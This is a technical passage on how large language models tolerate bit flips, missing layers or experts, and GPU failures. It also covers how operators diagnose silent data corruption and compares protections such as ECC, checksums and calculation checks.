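### Why random and worst-case results are compatible

A random test estimates how often damage ruins a model, while a worst-case search asks whether any small change can ruin it. Liu and Chen's trials make it possible to estimate roughly how many bits are fatal. If a model has K fatal bits and each has a 0.0003 chance of flipping, the chance that at least one flips is

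1 − (1 − 0.0003)ᴷ.

For OPT-125M, a failure rate of 5.2% gives about 180 fatal bits among 680 million. For Qwen2.5-7B, 3.4% gives about 115 among 52 billion. Both estimates assume that every failure came from a single bit. If some came from several flips together, the true numbers are lower.

One random flip in Qwen2.5-7B's linear layers would therefore have about a 1 in 450 million chance of ruining the model. Even 13 million random flips, the number of faults Sun and colleagues injected in their tests, would have only about a 3% chance of hitting a fatal bit. If an operator ran 10,000 copies and each had one random flip, the chance that any copy collapsed would be about 1 in 45,000. Someone who already knows where a fatal bit is can ruin the model by flipping that bit alone. The same advantage explains why flipping the bits that Yan and colleagues selected in GGUF files did so much more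 harm than flipping random ones.

Super weights are just as hard to hit by accident. Llama-7B has only one among its nearly 7 billion weights, and many bit flips in that weight would change its value too little to matter.

These odds apply to integer weights. In a float16 or bfloat16 model, a random test can reveal serious failures after a few dozen bit flips, because some flips will probably hit a weight's highest exponent bit. The test will almost certainly miss the super weights, however.

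## When layers, experts or processors are missing

In a model with 7 billion weights, one transformer block contains about 200 million. A model can often run without a whole block from its middle, even though removing a single super weight may ruin it. Losing a processor, however, usually stops the service, even if the network could have run without the weights on that processor.

### How a model can run without a layer

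In studies of missing parts, "layer" usually means a whole block. Because of the residual connection, a layer turns its input x into x + f(x), where f(x) is the result of its attention and feed-forward parts. The final vector is therefore the token's embedding plus one contribution from each layer. Skipping a layer removes its contribution from this sum and changes the input of every later layer.

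Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, argue that a missing layer does little harm if the change it would have made, f(x), is small compared with its input, x, because the next layer then receives almost the same vector as before. They found that neighbouring layers deep in a network usually produce very similar vectors, except for the last layer. A missing layer near the start should do more harm, since more layers then work with a wrong input.

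Residual connections let activations bypass a missing layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) summarises earlier work in which image classifiers tolerated losing layers only if they had these connections. In the paper's own test on a transformer, only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, measured as agreement with the intact model. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Even at 95% agreement, the altered model's top-ranked token would differ from the intact model's at about 20 points in a 400-token answer, so the text would almost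 certainly change.

The effect also appears in Mamba, a type of non-transformer language model with residual connections but no attention. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports that about half of one model's layers could be removed with minimal effect on a narrow language task, though the first layer and layer 39 were essential.

### How many layers can go

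Gromov and colleagues looked for the run of neighbouring layers whose input and output vectors were most alike, removed it and briefly retrained the model. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, stayed almost flat at first and then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing:

| Model | Share of layers removed when accuracy fell to guessing |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45% to 55% |
| Mistral 7B | About 35% |
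| Phi-2 | About 25% |
| Qwen family | About 20% |

Retraining made only a modest difference to these scores, but the choice of layers made a large one. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last, without retraining, accuracy soon fell close to the level of guessing. As with Optimal Brain Damage, an accidental loss would probably do more harm than deliberate removal, so the table shows roughly the best case.

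The choice of layer matters even when only one is removed. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared ways of selecting layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. One method picked a layer whose removal raised perplexity by 2.5%, and another picked one whose removal raised it by 9.6%. With three layers removed, the increases were 10.2% and 24.3%.

MMLU also makes the damage look milder than it is. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, started falling as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. HellaSwag is also multiple-choice, so the format can't fully explain the difference. MMLU scores still didn't fall early when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reaches a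 similar conclusion, but adds that the pattern depends strongly on the model and on how it is measured.

### What the damaged model writes

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed 25% of the layers from several models and retrained the pruned models on answers written by the intact versions. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write.

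They then retrained both pruned models only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which should have favoured recovery on that test. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning.

Shrestha and colleagues also removed one layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Summaries of news articles usually remained good, but scores in mathematics and programming dropped sharply at certain layers, which differed between models. They identified several kinds of failure:

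- **Repetition and rambling.** Removing early or late layers often made the text repetitive. Without layer 24, Mistral gave valid answers but then kept writing.
- **Wrong arithmetic.** Llama lost accuracy on problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 when a middle layer was missing. The test looked only at the first token of the answer, so errors building up over a long text can't be the cause.
- **Broken syntax.** Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused many unbalanced brackets in its programs.

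The text from Qwen and Llama still read normally near their sharpest drops, so a check for repetition would miss some of the worst damage.

### Self-repair

Later layers can partly make up for a missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the attention part of one layer and found that another layer changed its contribution to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might make the network better able to withstand losing them.

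In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in different ways. Later parts of the model restored some of a missing head's effect, but usually not all of it. The amount restored varied widely between prompts, and on some prompts the later parts overcorrected.

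Rushing and Nanda describe two mechanisms. The first is the final normalisation, which divides the vector by its size. If the missing head leaves the vector smaller, the other contributions are divided by a smaller number and end up larger. For example, if the vector's size falls from 10 to 9, they grow by about 11%. The second is small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier layers have added. When there is less to cancel, they subtract less.

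The weights themselves don't change during self-repair, so the model doesn't recover further with time. The compensation also depends on later layers being intact.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers another reason why the damage from some missing components stays limited. In the models it examines, layers in the second half depend very little on each other's results, so skipping one mainly removes that layer's own contribution. Nearly all layers still contribute something to the current token.

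Lad and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing about 70% of attention heads, or 20% of feed-forward parts, had minimal effect on the tasks tested.

### Missing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, most single experts are even easier to lose. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* compares the removal of random experts with the removal of the few "super experts" that produce the model's huge activations. The scores are for GSM8K, except for DeepSeek-R1, which took a harder mathematics test called MATH-500:

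| Model | Super experts | Intact model | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 37.8% | 9.8% | 37.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 57.3% | 24.3% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 97.6% | 4.0% | 98.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 could no longer solve the problems, although its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Qwen3's output became repetitive, but it still solved 42% of GSM8K.

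Removing many experts harms a model even when they are chosen carefully. *REAP the Experts* (2025) introduced a method that removes the experts that contribute least to a layer's output. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tested it on business tasks in several languages. Removing 25% of Qwen3-30B's experts did almost no harm except when the model had to generate text. Removing 50% lowered scores by 22.2 points on descriptions of web domains and 25.0 points on email templates. Much of the loss came from invalid JSON, broken formatting, untranslated phrases and text that didn't stop, which may not show up in an average score.

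### Parts the model can't do without

The program has no starting vector without the embedding table and can't compute token scores without the output matrix. A mixture-of-experts model also can't select experts without its routers.

The first layer is nearly as important. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding table, since later layers are trained on vectors that it has already processed. When they removed the first layer, the models spread their probability over many unrelated tokens.

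Evidence on the last layer is more mixed. Swapping the last two layers was disastrous in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged. Garcia made a harsher change to GPT-2-Medium, overwriting one layer with a copy of another. This shifted token probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.036 for the most similar pair of layers, but by more than 2.0 for every pair that included the first or last layer.

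### Whether pruned models tolerate less damage

Pruning removes spare weights, so losing more weights might harm a pruned model more than an unpruned one. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They removed up to 80% of its weights, retrained it and then set random shares of the remaining weights to zero.

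With 40% of the remaining weights zeroed, average accuracy was 70% for the unpruned network, 94% after 40% pruning and 72% after 80% pruning. With 80% zeroed, every version's accuracy was close to chance. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning didn't significantly increase sensitivity. But they ran each test only five times, and the unpruned network's accuracy with 40% zeroed had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the differences between these averages are weak evidence.

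The measure also favours the pruned networks. After 80% pruning, zeroing 40% of the remaining weights destroys only 8% of the original number. The comparison is fair if a smaller network occupies less memory and so suffers fewer faults, but it doesn't show that a pruned network can lose as many weights as an unpruned one.

The sharp drops in accuracy that Gromov and colleagues found suggest that pruning a large language model leaves it less able to tolerate further losses. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, and its MMLU score collapsed after it lost between 32 and 40 of them. If someone has already removed 30, losing another ten could cause the same collapse.

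### Losing one of eight processors

In a few experimental designs, losing a processor means losing only a small part of the network. In *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, Senysh and Bychkov (2025) run each neuron on its own microcontroller. If one fails, the others treat its output as zero and continue. They claim that the network keeps its accuracy with up to 15% of its neurons missing, which is only three of the 20 neurons in its middle layers.

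Companies usually run large language models on GPUs, each of which holds a much larger share of the model. What happens when one of eight GPUs fails depends on how the operator has divided the model:

| What each GPU holds | What is lost | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| A slice of every layer | An eighth of every layer | The service stops and restarts |
| Consecutive layers | Ten layers in a row, if the model has 80 | The service stops and restarts |
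| Different experts | An eighth of the experts in every layer | The service stops and restarts |
| A complete copy of the model | One copy | The other seven copies continue |

Such failures are common in large installations. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) cites an average availability of 99.5% per server. With 40 servers, the chance that at least one is down at any moment is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%.

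The communication software is one reason the whole service stops. Gloo, a library that PyTorch uses, makes every remaining process abort when one fails. Nvidia's NCCL may report an error or stall, although recent versions let a program form a smaller group of processes. Programs record sequences of GPU operations in advance to save time, but these recordings contain fixed memory addresses and become invalid if the program has to set up communication again.

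### A slice of every layer

In tensor parallelism, each GPU calculates part of every layer's result, and the GPUs add the parts together. If one GPU is missing, the sum can't be completed and every request stops at the next layer. Experiments that remove single attention heads don't show how well the network would work without an eighth of every layer, which is what it would lose if one of eight GPUs failed.

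When one of a server's eight GPUs fails, the model is hard to divide evenly among the other seven. Llama-3.1-70B has eight pairs of key and value heads, so one GPU would have to handle two pairs while the others wait. Standard programs can split a model this way only across one, two, four or eight GPUs. They therefore restart on four and leave three idle. Mixtral 8x22B doesn't fit on four, so a server running it stays out of use.

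*FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can use all seven GPUs. Each GPU handles one pair of heads and also holds a copy of the eighth pair, which it uses for its own share of the requests. The system keeps the weights and a backup of the attention cache in the server's ordinary memory, and each GPU loads only its share of what is missing. In simulated outages, the system processed 1.28 times as many tokens as the standard fallback when running Llama, and 1.71 times as many when running Mixtral.

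Sometimes the program crashes but the GPU still works. *AnchorTP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate process to keep the weights and cache in GPU memory, so a crash of the main program doesn't erase them. It also allows unequal slices, so the model can run on any number of GPUs with enough memory.

*GhostServe* (2026) protects the attention cache by storing parity data instead of a full second copy. Parity data work like a saved total. If three GPUs hold the numbers 5, 2 and 4, and the server's memory holds their sum, 11, GhostServe can calculate any one missing number from the rest. It can recover from as many simultaneous GPU failures as it has sets of parity data. For short texts, it recalculates the lost cache instead, because that is quicker.

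### Consecutive layers

In pipeline parallelism, each GPU passes its output vectors to the next. If an 80-layer model is split evenly across eight GPUs and the sixth fails, layers 51 to 60 are missing and the seventh GPU waits for vectors that never arrive. According to *LUMEN* (2026), losing any worker process halts the whole group, as it does in tensor parallelism.

The network might be able to skip these ten layers, though it would probably get worse at math. They make up 12.5% of the model, well below the share whose removal made Llama-2-70B's MMLU score collapse. The network would not work without the first or last GPU, because they hold the embedding table and the output matrix.

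*SkipPipe* (2025) describes a training system that deliberately skips part of the pipeline, and includes tests of LLaMA-7B with 25% and 50% of its layers skipped. But a service that did this after a failure would give worse answers without users being notified, so a visible interruption is safer for most uses.

### Different experts

Expert parallelism spreads the experts over the GPUs and sends each token to those that hold the experts it needs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. If one of eight GPUs fails and the router uses all experts equally often, the chance that a token needs none of the lost experts in a given layer is

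(112/128) × (111/127) × … × (105/121) ≈ 33%.

Over 48 layers, almost every token would need at least one missing expert. If the eight GPUs hold the experts in numerical order, all three super experts are on two of those GPUs. Losing either of the two would probably do far more harm than losing any of the other six.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, reject continuing without the lost experts because users would no longer get the intended model. Their system, EEP, pauses and assigns every missing expert to another GPU. It uses a copy already on that GPU if there is one, then tries the other GPUs, and loads from ordinary memory as a last resort. Recorded GPU operations remain valid because EEP updates its routing tables without changing their memory addresses.

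Zhang and colleagues' system, Tarragon, runs attention and experts on separate GPUs. An expert needs only its weights and the current vector, so if its GPU fails, another copy can repeat its work immediately. Tarragon keeps spare copies in unused GPU memory. The attention GPUs hold the caches of unfinished answers, and Tarragon continuously backs up these caches.

### Complete copies and unfinished answers

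If each of eight GPUs holds a complete copy of the model and one fails, the service can send new requests to the other seven. Each then receives about 14% more work. If they were already more than 87.5% busy, requests arrive faster than the GPUs can process them and a queue builds up.

Each copy of a large model often needs several GPUs, and losing one of them disables the whole copy. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) reports that recovery can take several minutes and that operators routinely keep spare GPUs to make up for the lost capacity during that time.

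Unfinished answers need separate treatment because their attention cache disappears with the GPU. Zhang and colleagues estimate the delay as

restart time + time to process the prompt again + time to generate the lost tokens again.

For Mixtral 8x7B in vLLM, they measured 24 seconds for a restart, 1.68 milliseconds per layer for the prompt and 0.58 milliseconds per layer for each new token. If a GPU fails after 400 tokens, the delay with 32 layers is about

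24 + 32 × 0.00168 + 400 × 32 × 0.00058 ≈ 31.5 seconds.

A program that has saved the text so far can shorten the last part by processing those 400 tokens together, as it would process a prompt.

Repeating requests also takes capacity from other users. In a test described in the blog post *What happens if the GPU crashes while answering your ChatGPT request*, processing a recorded series of requests took 253 minutes without failures, 277 minutes when 10% of them had to start again, and 507 minutes when all of them did.

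### Recovery times

| System | Division of the model | Interruption with the older method | Interruption with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailSafe | A slice of every layer | 22 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| AnchorTP | A slice of every layer | Full restart and reload | Up to 11 times shorter |
| EEP | Different experts | 348 seconds | 11 seconds, then 8 seconds when the GPU returns |
| Tarragon | Experts and attention on separate GPUs | About 64 seconds | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds |

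These times come from different models and machines, and they don't all measure the same thing. FailSafe's 0.12 seconds covers only restoring the weights and cache. Xu, Xie and colleagues also simulated longer outages, allowing 10 seconds for each change in the number of GPUs. *GhostServe* lists other necessary steps, such as reconnecting the GPUs and recording their operations again.

EEP's figures cover the whole interruption. The service runs with reduced capacity between its two pauses. It returned to at least 95% of its earlier speed after 52 seconds. When 1 to 16 GPUs failed, the interruptions lasted 6 to 21 seconds. Users had to resend any requests that were in progress. In normal operation, EEP was at most 4.4% slower than a system without this protection.

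FailSafe, AnchorTP, EEP and Tarragon all keep the complete model available, so answers should be as good as before the failure. The wording may still differ, because dividing a calculation among fewer GPUs can change the rounding.

Fast recovery also depends on noticing the failure. EEP detects a failure when a GPU doesn't respond in time, so a GPU that responds promptly with wrong numbers would stay in service. Sun, Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude such silent data corruption.

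## Diagnosing a damaged model and choosing protections

When hardware or software fails silently, users notice only that the answers have gotten worse. A damaged file, a flipped bit in memory and a software bug can all produce the same bad text. An operator can tell these causes apart with a series of tests, starting with the easiest to run.

### The order of tests

Before testing, the operator should save the failing prompts, the model's answers, the settings and the name of the machine, because a restart can erase the damage and the evidence of it.

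| Test | Result that rules something out | Result that points to a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Check the file's SHA-256 value | A match rules out damage since publication | A mismatch points to the file, or to the operating system's copy of it in memory |
| Reload the weights | Continued errors rule out a one-off flip in the loaded weights | Recovery points to such a flip, or to something else that a restart clears |
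| Run fixed prompts with greedy decoding | Normal answers make severe, lasting damage to the weights unlikely | The same wrong answer every time points to a lasting fault, not unlucky sampling |
| Try another machine | The same errors rule out the first machine's hardware | Recovery points to the first machine's hardware, driver or configuration |
| Try another runtime (a different program that runs the same weights) | The same errors rule out a bug in one program | Recovery points to the first program |
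| Compare intermediate values with a trusted copy | Matching values rule out the network's calculation, which leaves the choice of tokens | The first mismatch shows where the error starts |

A wrong SHA-256 value can come from corrupted memory even when the file on disk is intact. When a program maps its weights file into memory, the operating system can keep those pages there after the program ends. A bit flip in them can therefore survive a restart of the program, and the checksum tool may read the same damaged pages. Restarting the computer forces it to read the file from disk again. If the value is then correct, the damage was in memory.

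If reloading cures the problem, the operator should still record which machine it was. A second flip on the same machine suggests failing hardware.

Fixed prompts are useful only if the operator saved the model's answers to them before the damage. Sending one request at a time avoids differences in output caused by batching. The prompts should include questions that the undamaged model barely gets right, since small damage affects those first. Saving the scores of the top few tokens also makes the test more sensitive, because damage can shift the scores without changing the text.

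Greedy decoding may bypass the code that picks tokens at random, so a test that uses it can miss a fault there. The operator should repeat some prompts at the normal settings. If only those answers are bad, the likely cause is the sampling code or a setting such as the temperature.

Moving the model to another machine is still worthwhile after the first machine passes a standard hardware test. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs that had silently produced wrong results in a large production cluster. They report that the usual synthetic tests, short programs that exercise the hardware, miss more than 60% of defective devices.

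### Two cases of nonsense without damaged weights

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started producing nonsensical text. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an optimisation that introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers representing tokens. Inference kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU, gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI resolved the incident with a software fix and doesn't mention damage to the weights. Reloading the weights on the same servers would presumably not have helped, but a server with a different GPU configuration might have given normal answers.

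Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a more complicated case with three bugs that overlapped in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Testing a single healthy server with fixed prompts would not have revealed the problem.

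The second bug was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors. Flipped bits can cause the same symptoms, so engineers can't identify the cause from the text alone.

The third bug was in the compiler for Google's TPUs, processors designed for machine learning. To save time, the servers used an approximate search for the tokens with the highest probabilities. This search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The error also depended on which operations ran before and after the search, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed that workaround.

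The search code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested the fault was in the TPU software. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one. Its routine evaluations had missed the problems, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on its production systems.

### Ekka: finding the faulty step in serving software

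Comparing intermediate values takes the most work, because two programs may divide the same network differently. For example, one may calculate queries, keys and values in a single step and the other in three. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) automates the comparison.

They first studied 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was lower accuracy with text that still looked valid. One bug lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 model on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, by nearly 30% without warning. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was restricting attention to recent text in every layer instead of only in some. Developers switched settings on and off or reduced the problem to a small test in more than 60% of the 70 cases, and they compared the program with another one in about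 half.

Ekka uses a language model to match the corresponding parts of the two programs and to write code that puts their results in the same form. It then has to distinguish a bug from ordinary rounding. For each part, it calculates

R = ‖suspect − exact‖ / ‖trusted − exact‖

where "suspect" and "trusted" are the two programs' results in low precision, "exact" is the trusted program's result in full precision, and the bars denote the size of a difference. If rounding puts the trusted result off by 0.02 and the suspect result is off by 0.022, R is 1.1. If the suspect result is off by 0.2, R is 10. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

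R stayed below about 1.4 in 99% of comparisons in healthy parts, but ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000 in the faulty parts. Ekka looks for the first part where R rises above 1.5 and stays high, because the error carries into later parts.

Each run of Ekka names three parts that may be faulty and counts as a success if one of them is right, so an engineer still has to check them. On 17 real bugs, 80% of single runs succeeded. With five runs per bug, Ekka succeeded at least once on 15 of the 17 (88%). A diagnosis costs about $30. Two general-purpose coding agents did clearly worse. Gu and colleagues left out bugs that they couldn't reproduce with reasonable effort, including some in very large models, so the success rate could be lower in practice. Ekka also diagnosed four bugs that were still open, including one of the 17, and developers confirmed all four.

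Gu and colleagues consider the method less suitable for hardware corruption because it needs a reproducible error. A permanently flipped bit in a weight might cause one, but a processor that fails now and then wouldn't.

### BitFlipScope: locating and repairing damaged weights

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) searches for the damaged weights in a model. If a clean copy is available, it runs the same text through both models and compares the vectors after each block. The vectors match, apart from rounding, until the damaged block. It then compares the attention and feed-forward parts of that block, uses checksums to find the tensor that differs, and compares that tensor's weights one by one. In a model with 16 blocks, this takes about 17 million comparisons of individual numbers instead of 1.9 billion.

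The method for a model without a clean copy relies on the residual connection. The program takes one block at a time, multiplies its contribution, f(x), by values of a factor α between 0.6 and 1.4, and measures how well the model predicts correct answers. These changes have little effect in a healthy block, but in a damaged one, strengthening the contribution makes the predictions clearly worse and weakening it makes them better. Testing eight values of α in each of 32 blocks takes 256 runs, but the results suggest that two values per block, or 64 runs, would be enough.

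Karamat and colleagues tested four blocks in each of two Llama models with 8-bit weights, flipping one bit at a time. Both methods found the damaged block every time. The method without a clean copy also raised no false alarm on an undamaged model. Copying the damaged tensor from the clean model restored full accuracy. Without a clean copy, they switched off the damaged block's contribution, with these results on MMLU, the multiple-choice test:

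| Model | Undamaged | One bit flipped | Damaged block switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

BitFlipScope's perfect record in eight blocks is limited evidence, because the researchers picked bits that were likely to ruin the model. A flip that spoils only a few answers would be harder to locate. The repaired models may also be worse than the table suggests, since a missing block can harm mathematics and programming far more than multiple-choice answers. An operator who still has the original file can reload it, so BitFlipScope would be more useful on a device that holds the only available copy.

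### How often hardware corrupts data

Most public data on GPU errors comes from large clusters. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed 855 days of logs from Delta, a research system in Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The average time between errors was more than 30 times as long for GPU memory as for the rest of the GPU hardware. The memory figure counts only errors that ECC could not repair, because the logs omit the single-bit flips that ECC corrects automatically. A GPU without ECC would be exposed to those flips as well.

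Silent errors are harder to count. Meta (2025) puts them at about one fault per thousand devices. If that rate applies to GPUs, the chance that a server with eight of them contains at least one faulty one is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%.

A fault may depend on temperature, voltage and the numbers in the calculation, and may appear only after months of use. A device that passed its tests when new can therefore give wrong results later.

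Lockwood, in *Silent data corruption*, collects figures from two companies that train large models. Google reported an event every week or two. Meta reported six in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs, which works out as

16,000 × 54 / 6 = 144,000 GPU-days,

or roughly one event per 390 GPU-years. A single server with eight GPUs would have one about every 49 years on average. But averages are misleading here, because one defective GPU can produce wrong results repeatedly while most never do. Both companies could also count only the errors they noticed.

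Most fault-injection tests flip one bit at random, but faulty processors produce different errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU, using more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up less than half of the bit errors, and some results became zero, infinity or NaN. The errors also followed regular patterns across groups of threads. Tests that flip single random bits therefore represent damaged memory better than they represent a defective processor.

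People can also cause bit flips deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program. *ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a risk for models on shared servers. Researchers have since demonstrated it in graphics card memory too. Failure rates from normal operation can't predict this damage, because an attacker may be able to target the few bits that matter most.

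### What ECC repairs and what it misses

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A small textbook code shows how this works. To protect the four data bits 1011, it puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word. It then chooses the other four bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
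- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- The whole word: positions 1 to 8

The result is 01100110. If the bit in position 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 contain an odd number of 1s, and so does the whole word. Adding the group numbers, 2 + 4 = 6, gives the position of the error, and the hardware flips that bit back.

With two flips, the whole word has an even number of 1s again, but at least one group has an odd number. The hardware can detect the error but not locate it, so it reports an uncorrectable error. Three flips give the whole word an odd number of 1s, as one flip does. The hardware treats them as a single error, may change a bit that was correct, and passes on the wrong data. Real memory uses longer words, commonly 64 data bits with 8 check bits, and some designs can handle more errors.

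After a double flip, the Nvidia GPUs in Delta try to replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one. The A100 and H100 models can also end every program that uses the faulty address, so that the wrong data don't spread. If one of those programs is serving a language model, it stops and has to load the weights again. According to Cui and colleagues, these recovery mechanisms reduced the impact on applications in 70.6% of cases. In one case where they failed, memory errors continued for 17 days because nobody was monitoring them closely enough to reset the GPU.

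ECC protects a number only while it is in protected memory. If a processor miscalculates or a program loads a weight from a damaged file, the memory stores the wrong value with matching check bits. Huang and colleagues add that some GPUs lack full ECC, and that ECC may not cover all the memory inside the chip.

### Checking weights while the model runs

A program can detect corrupted weights by comparing checksums of the weights in memory with stored values. Guo, Liu and colleagues do this after every input, before the program returns its answer. With SHA-256, the check took 164 milliseconds for an image classifier that needed 21 milliseconds to classify an image. A simpler checksum, split into pieces that the GPU could process in parallel, took 0.37 milliseconds, or 1.8% of the classification time. If the check fails, the program can reload the correct weights.

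Those tests used small image classifiers, and the biggest layer in the largest one had 2.4 million weights. In a language model, reading the weights usually takes most of the time per token, so checking them all after every token could roughly halve the speed.

Checks at longer intervals take much less time overall. A GPU that reads 1 TB per second can read a 4 GB model in about 4 milliseconds, so one check per minute would take less than 0.01% of its time, if the checksum calculation keeps up. But damage could affect up to a minute of answers before the next check.

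Another option is to run one fixed input through the model and compare the final result with a stored one. Karamat and colleagues describe an existing method that does this, LM-Fix. It can miss bit flips that have little effect on the result, and the chosen input may not exercise every weight.

### Checking the calculation

Errors in a layer's matrix multiplication are easy to detect because the sum of its outputs for several vectors should equal its output for the sum of those vectors. Suppose a layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, 5b). It turns (1, 2) into (4, 10) and (3, 4) into (10, 20), and these outputs add up to (14, 30). The inputs add up to (4, 6), which the layer also turns into (14, 30). If the processor calculates 11 instead of 10 for one of the outputs, the two results no longer match. Real programs have to allow for rounding, so very small errors can go undetected.

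This version of the check doesn't detect a damaged weight, because the program uses the same wrong weight on both sides of the comparison. When the layer processes only one vector, the sum is the vector itself, so the check repeats the whole calculation. With 32 vectors, the extra multiplication is about one thirty-second of the original work.

Huang and colleagues applied this check only to the layers they recommend protecting, such as the down-projection. In their tests, this prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults while covering only about 31% of the matrix calculations. They estimated the slowdown from the amount of arithmetic, so the actual slowdown could differ.

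A program can also limit the size of intermediate results. *FT2*, by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, records the lowest and highest values in important layers while the model produces its first token. It then widens this range somewhat and forces later values to stay within it. A layer counts as important if it is not followed by a scaling step or activation function that could reduce an extreme value. Across seven models, the method cut the rate of silent errors by an average of 92.92% and increased running time by 3.42%.

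FT2 covers calculation errors and relies on ECC for memory faults. If a damaged weight produces enormous values during the first token, the method may record them as normal. It also can't detect a wrong value within the accepted range. Limits need careful testing in other settings too. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* found that a suitable limit reduced the harm during training but didn't prevent NaNs, and that it could make training worse on healthy hardware.

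Huang and colleagues' other proposals target the first token, which often determines a short answer. Their program processes the prompt, generates the first token twice from the same attention cache and starts again if the two tokens differ. This caught 82.20% of the harmful calculation faults they injected while the model was processing the prompt or generating the first token, and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, so both attempts gave the same wrong token. A damaged weight can also make both attempts give the same wrong token. The method requires greedy decoding, since random sampling would cause false alarms.

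During faults, Phi's accuracy on ARC, the science test, rose from 78.46% to 81.76% when the prompt included ten worked examples instead of none. Longer prompts take more time to process, though, and too many examples can lower accuracy.

Their last proposal, using 8-bit integers in the down-projection layers, is harder to justify. It raised Phi's accuracy during faults from 81.76% to 83.01% on ARC, but lowered its accuracy without faults from 85.20% to 84.39%. If a share p of all answers suffers a fault, the change improves average accuracy only if

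1.25p > 0.81(1 − p), so p > 39%.

The threshold is about 31% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. No normal server has nearly that many faults, so the change would usually do more harm than good.

### Comparing the protections

| Protection | Cost | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Commonly 8 extra bits of memory for every 64 | Some errors of three or more bits, wrong calculations, damage already in the file |
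| File checksum | One reading of the whole file | Later damage in memory, wrong calculations |
| Repeated checks of weights in memory | Under 2% in small classifiers, possibly half the speed of a language model if it checks after every token | Damage between checks, wrong calculations |
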